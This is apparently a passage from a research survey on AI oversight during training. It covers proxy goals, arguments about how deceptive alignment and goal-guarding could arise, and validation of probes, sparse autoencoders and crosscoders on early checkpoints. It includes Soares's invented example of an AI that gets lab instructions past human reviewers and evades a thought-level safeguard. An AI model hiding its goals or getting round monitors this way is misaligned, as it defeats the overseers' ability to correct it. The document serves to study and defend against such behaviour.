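There is good evidence that models learn proxies. Hubinger describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game, in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. It learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Ngo and colleagues describe another agent, rewarded for opening boxes that each needed a key. It trained in levels with more boxes than keys, and in levels with more keys than boxes it still competently collected keys it could not use. Both experiments are small and old, but they show that a model can skilfully pursue the wrong thing.

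Hubinger expects a model's understanding of the world to improve faster than its proxies because improving a proxy brings diminishing returns. A rough proxy already earns most of the available reward, while more knowledge of the world keeps helping with hard tasks. He makes an exception for pretraining. Because predicting text is a simple objective, he guessed, without much confidence, that pretraining alone would not make language models deceptive. His argument therefore applies mainly to post-training, when developers train models on more complicated objectives.

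He also considers a benign alternative, in which training replaces the proxy with a pointer to whatever the model knows about its developers' wishes. But the pointer can be slightly wrong. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but not if a person raised it. Correcting such errors takes a lot of training. A deceptive model doesn't have this problem, because it does what the developers want as soon as it works out what that is.

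The claim that a proxy can easily become a long-term goal is much less secure. Each small training step has to raise the reward, and Carlsmith doubts that extending a goal's time horizon slightly would raise it. The model might still be in training when the new horizon ended, in which case it would gain nothing by pretending. He compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny adjustment to the man's brain would make him plan for the distant future. Carlsmith does not think this settles the question, because a network has so many weights that there may be a gradual route nobody would think of. People who doubted that eyes could evolve overlooked such a route.

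A model could also acquire a long-term goal without any such conversion. Carlsmith notes that a model unaware of other episodes may do equally well with the goal "get gold coins in this episode" or "get gold coins over all time". If it learns the second, it will have a motive to pretend to cooperate as soon as it understands training. This seems the most worrying case for the oversight gap, because the two goals may lead to identical behaviour when the model acquires one of them. An overseer would then have to use the model's activations to tell them apart.

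Hubinger's conclusion also depends on the model being able to keep its goal. Carlsmith calls this the goal-guarding hypothesis, the claim that seeking reward is a good way for a model to prevent changes to its goals. This hypothesis might be false. A deceptive model needs extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour now serves its goal later, so training that strongly favours less computation could gradually turn it into a model that simply seeks reward. Carlsmith adds that a strong preference for simple goals could have the opposite effect.

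If training has low path dependence, early proxies would not decide the result, so the gap itself would be harmless, but the finished model might still be unsafe. Hubinger argued that training might favour deception because almost any simple long-term goal can motivate it, while an honest model has to represent in detail what the developers want. In that case, an early check would not help, and developers would have to change the data or the training method.

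High path dependence, on the other hand, gives an overseer an opportunity. Hubinger points out that people could inspect and correct a model's proxies early in training, when nothing in the model is trying to hide them. The time available would be:

time to act = step at which the model becomes situationally aware − step at which a tool can read its proxies

If this is negative, the model could already be protecting a goal by the time the overseer can read it.

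### How later training could remove it

Early proxies would matter less if later training reliably removed them. The argument for this is that a wrong goal sooner or later leads to a wrong action, which lowers the model's reward. A model that doesn't know it is in training has no reason to hide its goal, so training can expose and correct the error. Developers can speed this up by creating situations in which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions. For instance, Carlsmith suggests offering the coin-collecting model a choice between coins in this episode and more coins later, and penalising it if it chooses to wait.

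How well this works depends on how often the proxy leads the model astray:

pressure on a proxy ≈ how often it leads to a wrong action × reward lost each time

In the CoinRun levels, going right always led to the coin, so training put no pressure on the agent to pursue the coin instead. If developers moved the coin in 1% of levels and the agent lost all its reward there, it would lose 1% of its reward on average by going right, and training would have something to correct. But a situation that developers never include in training adds no pressure, however badly the model would behave in it.

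In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm), Joe Carlsmith considers this the most important obstacle. There may be too many possible long-term proxies for developers to anticipate, and developers may not know when a model becomes situationally aware. A model that has read a great deal about AI in pretraining may already be close to that point, which would leave little time for corrections. A model can also form a long-term goal after it becomes aware, when penalties may only teach it to hide the goal.

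Some of these difficulties can be studied experimentally. Carlsmith proposes training models without situational awareness on episodes of different lengths, then measuring how far ahead their goals extend. Such models cannot fake their results to escape correction. He also suggests moving some training on human feedback earlier, so that it influences a model's goals before the model becomes situationally aware.

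There is some evidence that later training changes a model's dispositions, though not necessarily for the better. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that the measured values of Olmo-3, an open language model, changed during post-training. Some of the changes may have been unintended, such as the model becoming less safe after a stage that trained it on people's preferences between answers. "Values" here means general considerations, such as humour or sensitivity about mental health, that influence answers to subjective questions. A model can have these without having a goal as defined above.

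OpenAI's alignment blog describes models that try to produce whatever they believe their grader will reward. Such a model may value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other objective. If its behaviour improves during post-training, it can be hard to tell whether the model has lost its original goal or learned to conceal it.

Capabilities also seem to change continuously with the weights, which is another reason for optimism. If deception is a capability, training should produce a clumsy deceiver before a skilled one. Developers could use better-informed graders and staged opportunities to cheat, so that the clumsy deceiver earns less reward than an honest model. Training would then move away from deception before the model became good at it.

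Continuity alone cannot guarantee that developers will see clumsy attempts at deception before successful ones. A continuous change can still be very steep, especially in a model with a memory, which can learn a lot between training steps. The argument from continuity also equates having a capability with using it. Suppose a model learns about human psychology and persuasion from harmless tasks. When planning, it sometimes considers deceiving people but rejects the idea because it would probably get caught. Once its skills improve enough, it deceives someone for the first time and succeeds. The underlying skills grew gradually, but developers never saw a clumsy attempt that they could penalise. They would have needed to catch the model considering deception, which requires internal checks rather than behavioural tests.

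### How harmless skills could combine

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, argues that a model could pass every internal check for the precursors of deception and still end up deceiving people. In his view, whether deception would help a model reach its objective is a fact about the world, and a capable model is good at discovering and using such facts. It does this by combining general skills that are each useful and harmless, and developers cannot remove those skills without making the model much less capable.

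He illustrates this with an invented AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it so that any line of thought leading towards deception shuts down. People review the instructions, so long ones cause long delays. The AI detects this pattern and estimates a small risk that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years, but whenever it starts to reason about the reviewers, its reasoning stops. A monitoring process detects the interruption and applies a general technique, which is to translate the problem into an abstract network of points and connections and solve it there. The solution is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen smaller requests first. This gets the instructions past the reviewers without triggering the safeguard, which has never had to work on problems in this abstract form.

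Soares admits the details are unlikely. The story is still a good argument against tools that look only for deceptive thoughts or early versions of them. It is a weaker argument against checking for something deception requires. The AI in the story is already pursuing a result that human review might delay, and a reliable test for myopia would probably have flagged that. But developers who want an AI to run long experiments may not want a myopic one.

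In a more general reply to doubts about internal checks, Hubinger argues that the tools don't have to recognise every kind of deception as long as they stop it from developing. If deception enters a model gradually, preventing it could be much easier than detecting it in a model that is already skilled at hiding. Soares answers that even if training is gradual, the quantity the overseer is watching may not change gradually. For example, a technique for translating problems can improve over thousands of harmless uses before the model first uses it to evade people.

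Hubinger's reply therefore works only if the tool measures something that grows along with the danger and the tool is ready before that growth begins. Soares sees two other options. Developers could ensure that deceiving people would not help the model, or they could understand its reasoning well enough to notice when harmless skills start to combine in a dangerous way, which would require far more than a list of forbidden thoughts.

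### What each position predicts

These positions lead to different expectations about what researchers would see if they trained several copies of a model and compared their checkpoints.

| Position | Expected observations |
|---|---|
| A dangerous goal needs concepts, so the gap is harmless | Concepts of outcomes and of training become readable before any sign of a long-term goal. Changing the earliest training does not change the final goal. |
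| Early proxies last | Copies that differ only in their early training end up with different goals. Once the copies are situationally aware, further training does little to reduce the difference. |
| Later training overwrites early proxies | Copies with different early proxies become alike after the same later training, both in their activations and in their behaviour in unfamiliar situations. |
| Harmless skills combine into deception | Checks for deceptive thoughts find nothing at one checkpoint after another. A capable model then deceives people skilfully, with no clumsy attempts beforehand. |

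## What do the checking tools report on a barely trained network?

Most checking tools always return an answer, and few can report that a checkpoint contains nothing to measure. A probe gives a label for every activation, an automatic labeller writes a description for every feature, and a multiple-choice test produces a percentage even when the network cannot read the questions. Testing the positions above means comparing checkpoints, including very early ones, so it matters what the tools return when a network has learned almost nothing.

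Checking tools can mislead in three ways on a barely trained network. They can report a good property that the network lacks (a false pass) or a bad one that it lacks (a false alarm). They can also return a meaningless number, because the measurement assumes an ability that the network doesn't have yet. Suppose an overseer asks the frequency-only network how to make a poison and counts the harmful replies. The network writes "the the the", so the count is zero. It would be a false pass to conclude from this that the network tends to refuse such requests.

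### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, and the probe may learn the task from those examples instead of reading the answer from the network. For example, a part-of-speech probe can memorise a tag for each word if the activations identify the word the network has just read. Those tags will usually be right, since "the" is almost always a determiner and "Paris" almost always a proper noun. Even a random network's activations identify the word, because the network turns each word into its own list of numbers.

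Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, so their figures are history, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents their method as a baseline for probes. Alongside the real task they gave each probe a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has one of 45 tags chosen at random and keeps it wherever it appears. "Cat" might always count as a verb. The network has had no reason to learn these tags, so a probe that predicts them has presumably memorised them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

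selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The flexible probe could have learned nearly any list of tags. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer to 10 units, its selectivity rose to 16.6 points and its accuracy on the real tags hardly changed.

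They also probed a network with random context-processing layers, which still received ELMo's trained representations of single words. The linear probe scored 96.3% on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy barely distinguished the random layers from the trained one. Selectivity distinguished them more clearly, at 20.6 points for the random layers and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. But 20.6 is still high for random layers, so an overseer can't conclude from positive selectivity that the layers under test have learned anything without also knowing what an untrained network scores.

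The gap between the random layers and ELMo was clearer on a task that depends more on context, identifying which word each word attaches to grammatically. The simplest probe's selectivity was −4.3 points on the random layers and more than 6 on both layers of ELMo. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, since few safety-relevant concepts depend on single words.

An invented example shows how selectivity could change an overseer's conclusion. Suppose a probe has to decide whether each word refers to something that has yet to happen. "Tomorrow" nearly always does, while "meeting" depends on the sentence. In the control task a coin flip decides each word's label. All the figures in this table are made up:

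| Checkpoint | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 83% | 80% | 3 points |
| Step 1,000 | 85% | 81% | 4 points |
| Step 50,000 | 90% | 62% | 28 points |

An overseer who required 80% accuracy would conclude that the network already had a concept of the future before training began. Selectivity suggests that the probe mostly memorised words at the first two checkpoints and read something more from the network at the third.

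However, low selectivity doesn't prove that a concept is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study. Other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that activations cannot contain the information needed for a random task. They may well contain it, since a random tag depends only on the word.

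The control also has to test for the shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how far along the reasoning a state came from. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control. On a barely trained network, the likely shortcuts are the identity and frequency of words, so a control that tested only for position would miss them.

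### Feature dictionaries on random networks

A sparse autoencoder uses no labels, so it has none to memorise. But its features still need interpreting, and there are often tens of thousands of them, so researchers usually give the job to a language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores for these interpretations differ between trained and random networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

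The study used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, it compared the trained network, the checkpoint from step 0 and two re-randomised versions. Both re-randomised versions replaced trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one kept the trained representations of single words. As a control, the study also fed the trained network random noise in place of words, so that the same word gave a different input each time.

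Heap and colleagues then trained dictionaries on the activations and sampled 100 features from each. A Llama model with 70 billion weights read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. It then used the description to judge whether the feature had been active on marked words in other passages. The descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Only the dictionaries from the noise control scored clearly differently.

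Their sample features help explain this. In the step-0 version of the largest model, one feature was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, running shoes or simulators. A feature that responds to a single token is easy to describe and predict, and even an untrained network can have one.

Some descriptions were also badly wrong. In a network with re-randomised weights, one feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described it as nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". An overseer who searched the descriptions for signs of an interest in power would find this one and raise a false alarm.

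The same experiments include a good example of a meaningless number. To judge how much a dictionary leaves out, researchers compare two kinds of damage to the network's predictions:

loss score = rise in loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations ÷ rise in loss when zeros replace them

This score works for a trained network because replacing its activations with zeros ruins its predictions. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens already has a loss of ln(50,000), about 10.8, and replacing its activations can hardly make its predictions less informed. The score is then one number near zero divided by another. Heap and colleagues therefore treat it as meaningful only for the trained network.

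One measurement did separate the networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

entropy = −sum over tokens of (token's share of the activity × ln of that share)

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to ten tokens has an entropy of ln(10), about 2.3. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as you would expect if later layers handle more abstract information. In random networks, it stayed low. Trained networks also had features that were active on many different tokens but still easy to describe, whereas in random networks the descriptions tended to get worse as features were active on more tokens.

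Interpretability researchers responded quickly to the study. In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant blamed the scoring method and expected features from random networks to be much worse. Others pointed out that the test was not new. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They found many single-token features, could make little sense of the others, and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than word statistics alone would. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier sanity check of the same general kind, done in 2018 by Adebayo and colleagues on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected a network's output.

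The critics seem right that the scores are at fault, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries learn nothing extra from trained networks. But an overseer cannot read tens of thousands of features by hand at every checkpoint and would have to rely on some such score. A count of single-token features by layer might be an easily computed warning sign. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million features from five models and found the single-token ones concentrated at layer 0, so an overseer should be suspicious of a dictionary full of them in later layers.

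Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a different baseline from a random network. They left the language model intact but kept parts of the dictionary at or near their random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 when single features had to detect known concepts. In a test of whether editing features changes the model's output as intended, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. A causal test can therefore also give a good score for the wrong reasons.

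Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four dictionary designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. This could lead to a false pass, because such a dictionary would leave out the kind of concept that a network has only just acquired and seldom uses.

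### A network that guesses

Behavioural tests avoid the problem of interpreting activations, but they depend on the network understanding the question. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026), a study of how text about AI affects the models trained on it, used 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose between giving it the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own goals. The model answers "A" or "B". Because small models often favour one answer position, Tice and colleagues put each question in four formats and both answer orders, then averaged the results.

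The frequency-only network would choose between the letters without regard to the question. Suppose it picks "A" a fraction p of the time. In one order "A" is the misaligned answer, and in the other "B" is, so:

misalignment score = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = 50%

The frequency-only network gets the same score whether it always picks "A" or picks effectively at random. Tice and colleagues' model trained on unfiltered text scored 45%, and a model also trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI scored 51%. The frequency-only network therefore scores as more misaligned than the first and nearly as misaligned as the second, even though it has no disposition to choose either action.

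The 45% is hard to interpret too. A model that guessed on nine questions in ten and always chose the aligned action on the rest would choose the misaligned action 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 0% = 45% of the time. A model that understood every question could also choose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The first model needs more training before anyone can judge it, while the second needs correcting. Tice and colleagues found that the order of the options affected the unfiltered model's answers more than it affected their other models' answers, which suggests that at least some of the unfiltered model's answers were guesses.

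Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that the models would be familiar with the format. This makes the final scores easier to trust, but it complicates comparisons between checkpoints. The score of the model with the extra misalignment documents fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of those documents in its data had not changed. They could not explain the drop. Since the multiple-choice questions were introduced in the same period, the model may have become less inclined to choose misaligned actions, or it may have changed how it answers questions of this form.

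Guessing can also produce misleading scores after the earliest training steps. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from another model's training data and gave the model a personality test covering narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Each question has four answers, two of which indicate the trait, so a guesser again scores 50%. The filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues' explanation is that the filtered model probably knew little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers drifted towards chance. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that removing the text had made the model more psychopathic.

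### What a valid reading requires

The first requirement is an untrained baseline. If a tool gives a checkpoint much the same score as random weights, the score is not evidence of what training has produced. A step-0 network may be too weak a baseline. Heap and colleagues found that their re-randomised networks resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 networks did, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights. A tool could distinguish a checkpoint from step 0 by that difference alone, so the checkpoint should also be compared with a random network whose weights are the same size. If the checkpoint has already learned word frequencies, a fair baseline must include them too, like the one Ma and Rui used for their planning probes.

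The overseer also needs a control task suited to the tool. For a probe, this means random labels that preserve any shortcut the probe might be using. For a two-option test, it could be obvious questions in the same format, such as which of two words names a fruit. A network that gets half of those wrong has not shown that it can answer questions in this format, so its misalignment score should not count as evidence either way.

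If the tool passes both checks, a causal test can show whether the network uses what the tool has found. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) tests claims about what a feature does by removing it. Because large enough changes to the activations will disturb almost any network, the overseer should compare the effect of the tested change with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. The tested change should also affect the behaviour that the concept is supposed to influence, in the expected way.

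Finally, the tool must be able to return "not applicable". Liu and Deng note that current methods implicitly assume every feature has a meaning that can be put into words, and the description of the "Stark" feature shows how this assumption can mislead. An overseer should record "not applicable" whenever a score fails to beat its baselines. This result cannot count as a pass, because the concept may be absent or may be present but unreadable.

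## When in training do checkable concepts appear?

In the open language models that researchers have studied most closely, readable concepts begin to form after about 2 billion tokens of pretraining, and more abstract ones keep appearing for tens or hundreds of billions of tokens after that. These figures mostly cover concepts of grammar, topics and facts. Researchers have so far measured the concepts of harm and of being tested only from the end of pretraining onward.

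Most of the dates come from Pythia models. Each Pythia training step uses 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so we can convert steps into tokens:

tokens seen = steps × 1,024 × 2,048 ≈ steps × 2.1 million

Step 1,000 therefore comes after about 2.1 billion tokens, and the whole run of 143,000 steps takes about 300 billion.

### Chess concepts and copying

Researchers used probes to find when concepts appear in training before today's language models existed. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) studied a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The study fitted probes for human chess concepts at every layer of the network over the course of training, then plotted the probes' accuracy against training time and depth. These "what-when-where plots" show when each concept becomes readable and in which layers.

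The human concepts captured only part of what AlphaZero had learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, and tested whether four leading grandmasters could understand and apply such concepts. Any timetable made with probes for human concepts would omit the ones found only in AlphaZero's games.

The best-known early date in language model training is when induction heads form. These components continue a repeated sequence. If a passage mentions "Ada Okafor" and later "Ada" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that they form within a short window of training. Afterward, the models were worse at predicting a token that broke an earlier pattern, as expected of a network that has learned to copy. The window did not coincide with any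 scheduled change in the training settings, and small models trained on different data showed the same change. *PolyPythias* places the change at about 2.5 billion tokens, close to step 1,000 in a Pythia run.

These results are old, but the abrupt appearance of mechanisms still matters for oversight. An overseer who checks every few billion tokens could find no trace of a mechanism at one checkpoint and the complete mechanism at the next.

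### Following one feature through training

A crosscoder, the dictionary shared by several checkpoints, takes the activations that the same passage produces at each checkpoint and describes them all with one list of feature strengths:

activation at checkpoint c ≈ constant for c + f₁d₁(c) + f₂d₂(c) + f₃d₃(c) + …

The strengths f are the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own direction d for each feature. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and each strength multiplied by the length of the feature's direction. If a feature doesn't exist at an early checkpoint, a long direction there raises the penalty and makes the rebuilt activations less accurate, so training shrinks that direction almost to zero. Researchers can follow the feature across checkpoints by measuring the length of its direction at each one.

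Bayazit and colleagues used this method on Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights. They chose checkpoints by looking for sudden changes in the model's activations and in its accuracy on subject–verb agreement. Accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance level, at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. Their main crosscoder compared the checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The last is the end of training, by their slightly rounded count.

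To find out whether the model uses a feature, Bayazit and colleagues estimated its indirect effect on agreement, which is how much the model's preference for the right verb depends on that feature:

error score = ln(probability of the wrong verb) − ln(probability of the right verb)

indirect effect = error score with the feature set to zero − error score with the feature intact

Suppose that after "The bloggers" a model gives "are" a 60% probability and "is" 20%. The error score is ln(0.2 ÷ 0.6), about −1.1. If removing a plural-noun feature makes both verbs equally likely, the score rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.1. A positive effect means the feature was helping the model choose the correct verb.

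To see when a feature matters most, they divided the size of its effect at one checkpoint by the sum across all three. These shares are its relative indirect effect. Here are some of the features they labelled:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
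| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

After 1 billion tokens of training, the model relies mostly on particular words and word fragments. By 4 billion tokens, it has features for whole grammatical groups. More of these features become important later, although accuracy barely changes after 4 billion tokens.

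BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, also moved towards abstraction in a similar way. After 6 billion tokens of training, its feature for the main verb of a sentence worked only in English. Later checkpoints shared more features across languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi still had more features of its own, and most of its overlap with other languages came from punctuation.

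The shares don't show the size of the effect, so a feature that hardly matters anywhere could still score 0.99 at the last checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues reduced this problem by looking only at the features with the largest effects. They estimated those effects from gradients, which they acknowledge does not strictly establish causation. With only three checkpoints, they could tell only that the feature for plural nouns appeared somewhere between 1 and 4 billion tokens.

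### A turning point near 2 billion tokens

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) sought a finer timetable in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints at once, 20 of them from the first 10,000 steps, and studied the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. To check that the length of a direction tracks a feature, they also trained separate probes on each checkpoint of the smaller model. The probes' errors fell as the directions grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

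Some features were already present in the random starting weights. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Until then, the model mainly learned how often words and word pairs occur, and its loss came close to the lowest value possible from those frequencies alone. In these models, this stage therefore ended after roughly 2 billion tokens.

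The directions of most features also changed sharply around step 1,000, so that the directions before and after were almost at right angles. This has a practical consequence for probes. A linear probe scores an activation by how far it points along a fixed direction:

probe score = length of the activation × cos(angle between activation and probe direction) + constant

If a concept's direction turns by 90 degrees, the cosine between its old and new directions is zero, and the old probe no longer responds to it. An overseer could validate a probe at step 500 and find it useless at step 2,000, even though the network still represents the concept. After the turning point, the directions rotated more slowly and stayed clearly similar to their final directions, so a probe made at step 5,000 is more likely to keep working.

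More complex features tended to appear later in training. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about 2 and 10 billion tokens, while features for repeated sequences and for wider context mostly appeared between 21 and 210 billion. But an overseer could not work out when a concept such as "being tested" will appear just by judging how complex it seems. When Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with when each feature peaked, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

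The dates for repeated sequences also seem to conflict with the 2.5 billion tokens given for induction heads, because the two measure different things. An induction head is a component that copies. Ge and colleagues examined one middle layer and counted a feature only if it was active on the second appearance of a sequence but not the first, at least 20 times among its strongest examples. A network could start copying well before any feature passed that test, so the date depends partly on the tool used to measure it.

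### School subjects and truth

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, measured when broader topics appeared during Pythia-12B's training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the finished model's responses to exam questions, had a language model label its features, and kept the labels with at most one error in a ten-passage check. They then applied the same autoencoder to 25 checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of the labelled concepts were active in the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and by 56 points between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and passed 99% by the end of training.

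These dates are less reliable than the crosscoders'. A dictionary trained only on the finished model detects a concept only in its final direction, and Ge and colleagues' results suggest that directions move. The share of active concepts also fell by 32 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000 before rising again. The model is unlikely to have lost so many school subjects and relearned them 10,000 steps later. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the features may have been reorganising, which would produce this pattern. They also report some activity for physics, law and philosophy from the first steps, which looks like a false reading because the network cannot have learned anything about law by then.

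Truth is closer to what an overseer cares about. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, asked why a network trained only to predict text would track whether statements are true. They argue that false statements tend to occur together. In a set of labelled news articles, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one false statement can therefore better predict the next statement.

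They tested this in a small artificial world. Every example contained two statements, each linking a subject to an attribute, as "France" might go with "Paris". With probability ρ both statements were correct, and otherwise both attributes were random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that has memorised the facts gains this much on the second attribute by tracking truth:

reduction in loss = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

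The gain is largest, about 0.69, at ρ = 0.5. In the main experiment, ρ was 0.99 and the gain was only about 0.06. The network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches and abruptly began to separate true from false after about 7,500. Raising ρ delayed the separation, which makes sense if training pushes less strongly towards it when the gain is smaller.

The network detected falsehood by comparing the attribute it predicted with the one in its input. It could do this only after memorizing which attribute to predict. Other concepts may depend on earlier ones in the same way, which would limit how early they can appear.

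Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same order in Pythia-6.9B. They gave it groups of four factual statements, with the first three either all true or all false. At the last statement, they measured how often the model completed the fact correctly and whether a linear probe could tell a true context from a false one. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

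| Step | Tokens | Facts completed correctly | AUC of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2 billion | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 6 billion | 24% | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 10 billion | 44% | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 42 billion | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 126 billion | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 88% | 0.83 |

The date when truth became readable can differ by a factor of twenty depending on the threshold used. The AUC first exceeds 0.5 at 6 billion tokens, is halfway from there to its final value at about 21 billion, and reaches 0.8 only at 126 billion. The 0.59 at 6 billion tokens could easily be noise, because the untrained network's score was 0.12 away from 0.5. The first score above 0.5 by more than 0.12 comes at 10 billion. This is a single run, and Ravfogel and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

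In this work, "true" means roughly "in agreement with what the training text usually says". The truth signal doesn't measure honesty, which also requires a model to report what it represents as true. But there is evidence that finished models use the signal. In Llama-3-8B, false sentences in the context made the correct answer less likely. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the activations towards "true", the correct answer tended to become more likely again.

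### How much the timing varies between runs

All the dates so far come from one training run per model. A different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, might have changed them. *PolyPythias* tested this by comparing ten runs at each size, from 14 million to 410 million weights. It used probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, names, sentiment and topic, and applied a penalty to discourage the probes from fitting random activations.

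Probe scores began to improve near step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and levelled off near step 10,000 (about 21 billion tokens) for most tasks. The timing was very stable across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 between their curves.

*PolyPythias* also sorted checkpoints into five states using statistics of the weights, such as their overall size. The first change of state came at about step 2,000 in every run of the 160-million-parameter model. In the 410-million-parameter model, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600, even excluding the two runs that had visibly gone wrong. The largest model tested was also the least regular, which is a reason for caution. But the states do not correspond to concepts, so the spread does not mean that concepts arrive tens of thousands of steps apart.

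The two bad runs left the usual sequence of states long before their test scores fell, which could in principle serve as an early warning. But *PolyPythias* needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

Runs that share a timetable can still learn different things. *PolyPythias* compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. The suggested explanation for the peak is that the models all start with the same wrong answer. An overseer who compared several runs at that stage, before they have learned much, would therefore find out little about how they will later differ.

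### Harm, being tested and personality

Researchers have probed finished models for the concept of a harmful request, but their results show only the latest point in training at which it could have appeared. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on base models (models before post-training) from four families. The probes were about as accurate on two later versions, a reasoning model and a chat model, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees, which still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.82. Some concept of a harmful request is therefore readable by the end of pretraining in these families. The concept is rough, since the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

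The point in training when a model starts to recognise harm needs to be dated separately from the point when it starts refusing to help with it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found a different direction in the model's activations for each, and in one test, steering along the two directions had opposite effects on behaviour. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training changes the refusal direction, so the base model's refusal direction works poorly on post-trained models. An overseer who finds that a base model recognises harmful requests therefore still doesn't know how the finished model will refuse them.

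*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the concept of being tested in Olmo-3 after pretraining and after each of three post-training stages. In the base model, a linear probe could already separate test prompts from ordinary use. Post-training stabilised the probe's direction, which was almost identical across the three later stages, and made it more effective at changing the model's output.

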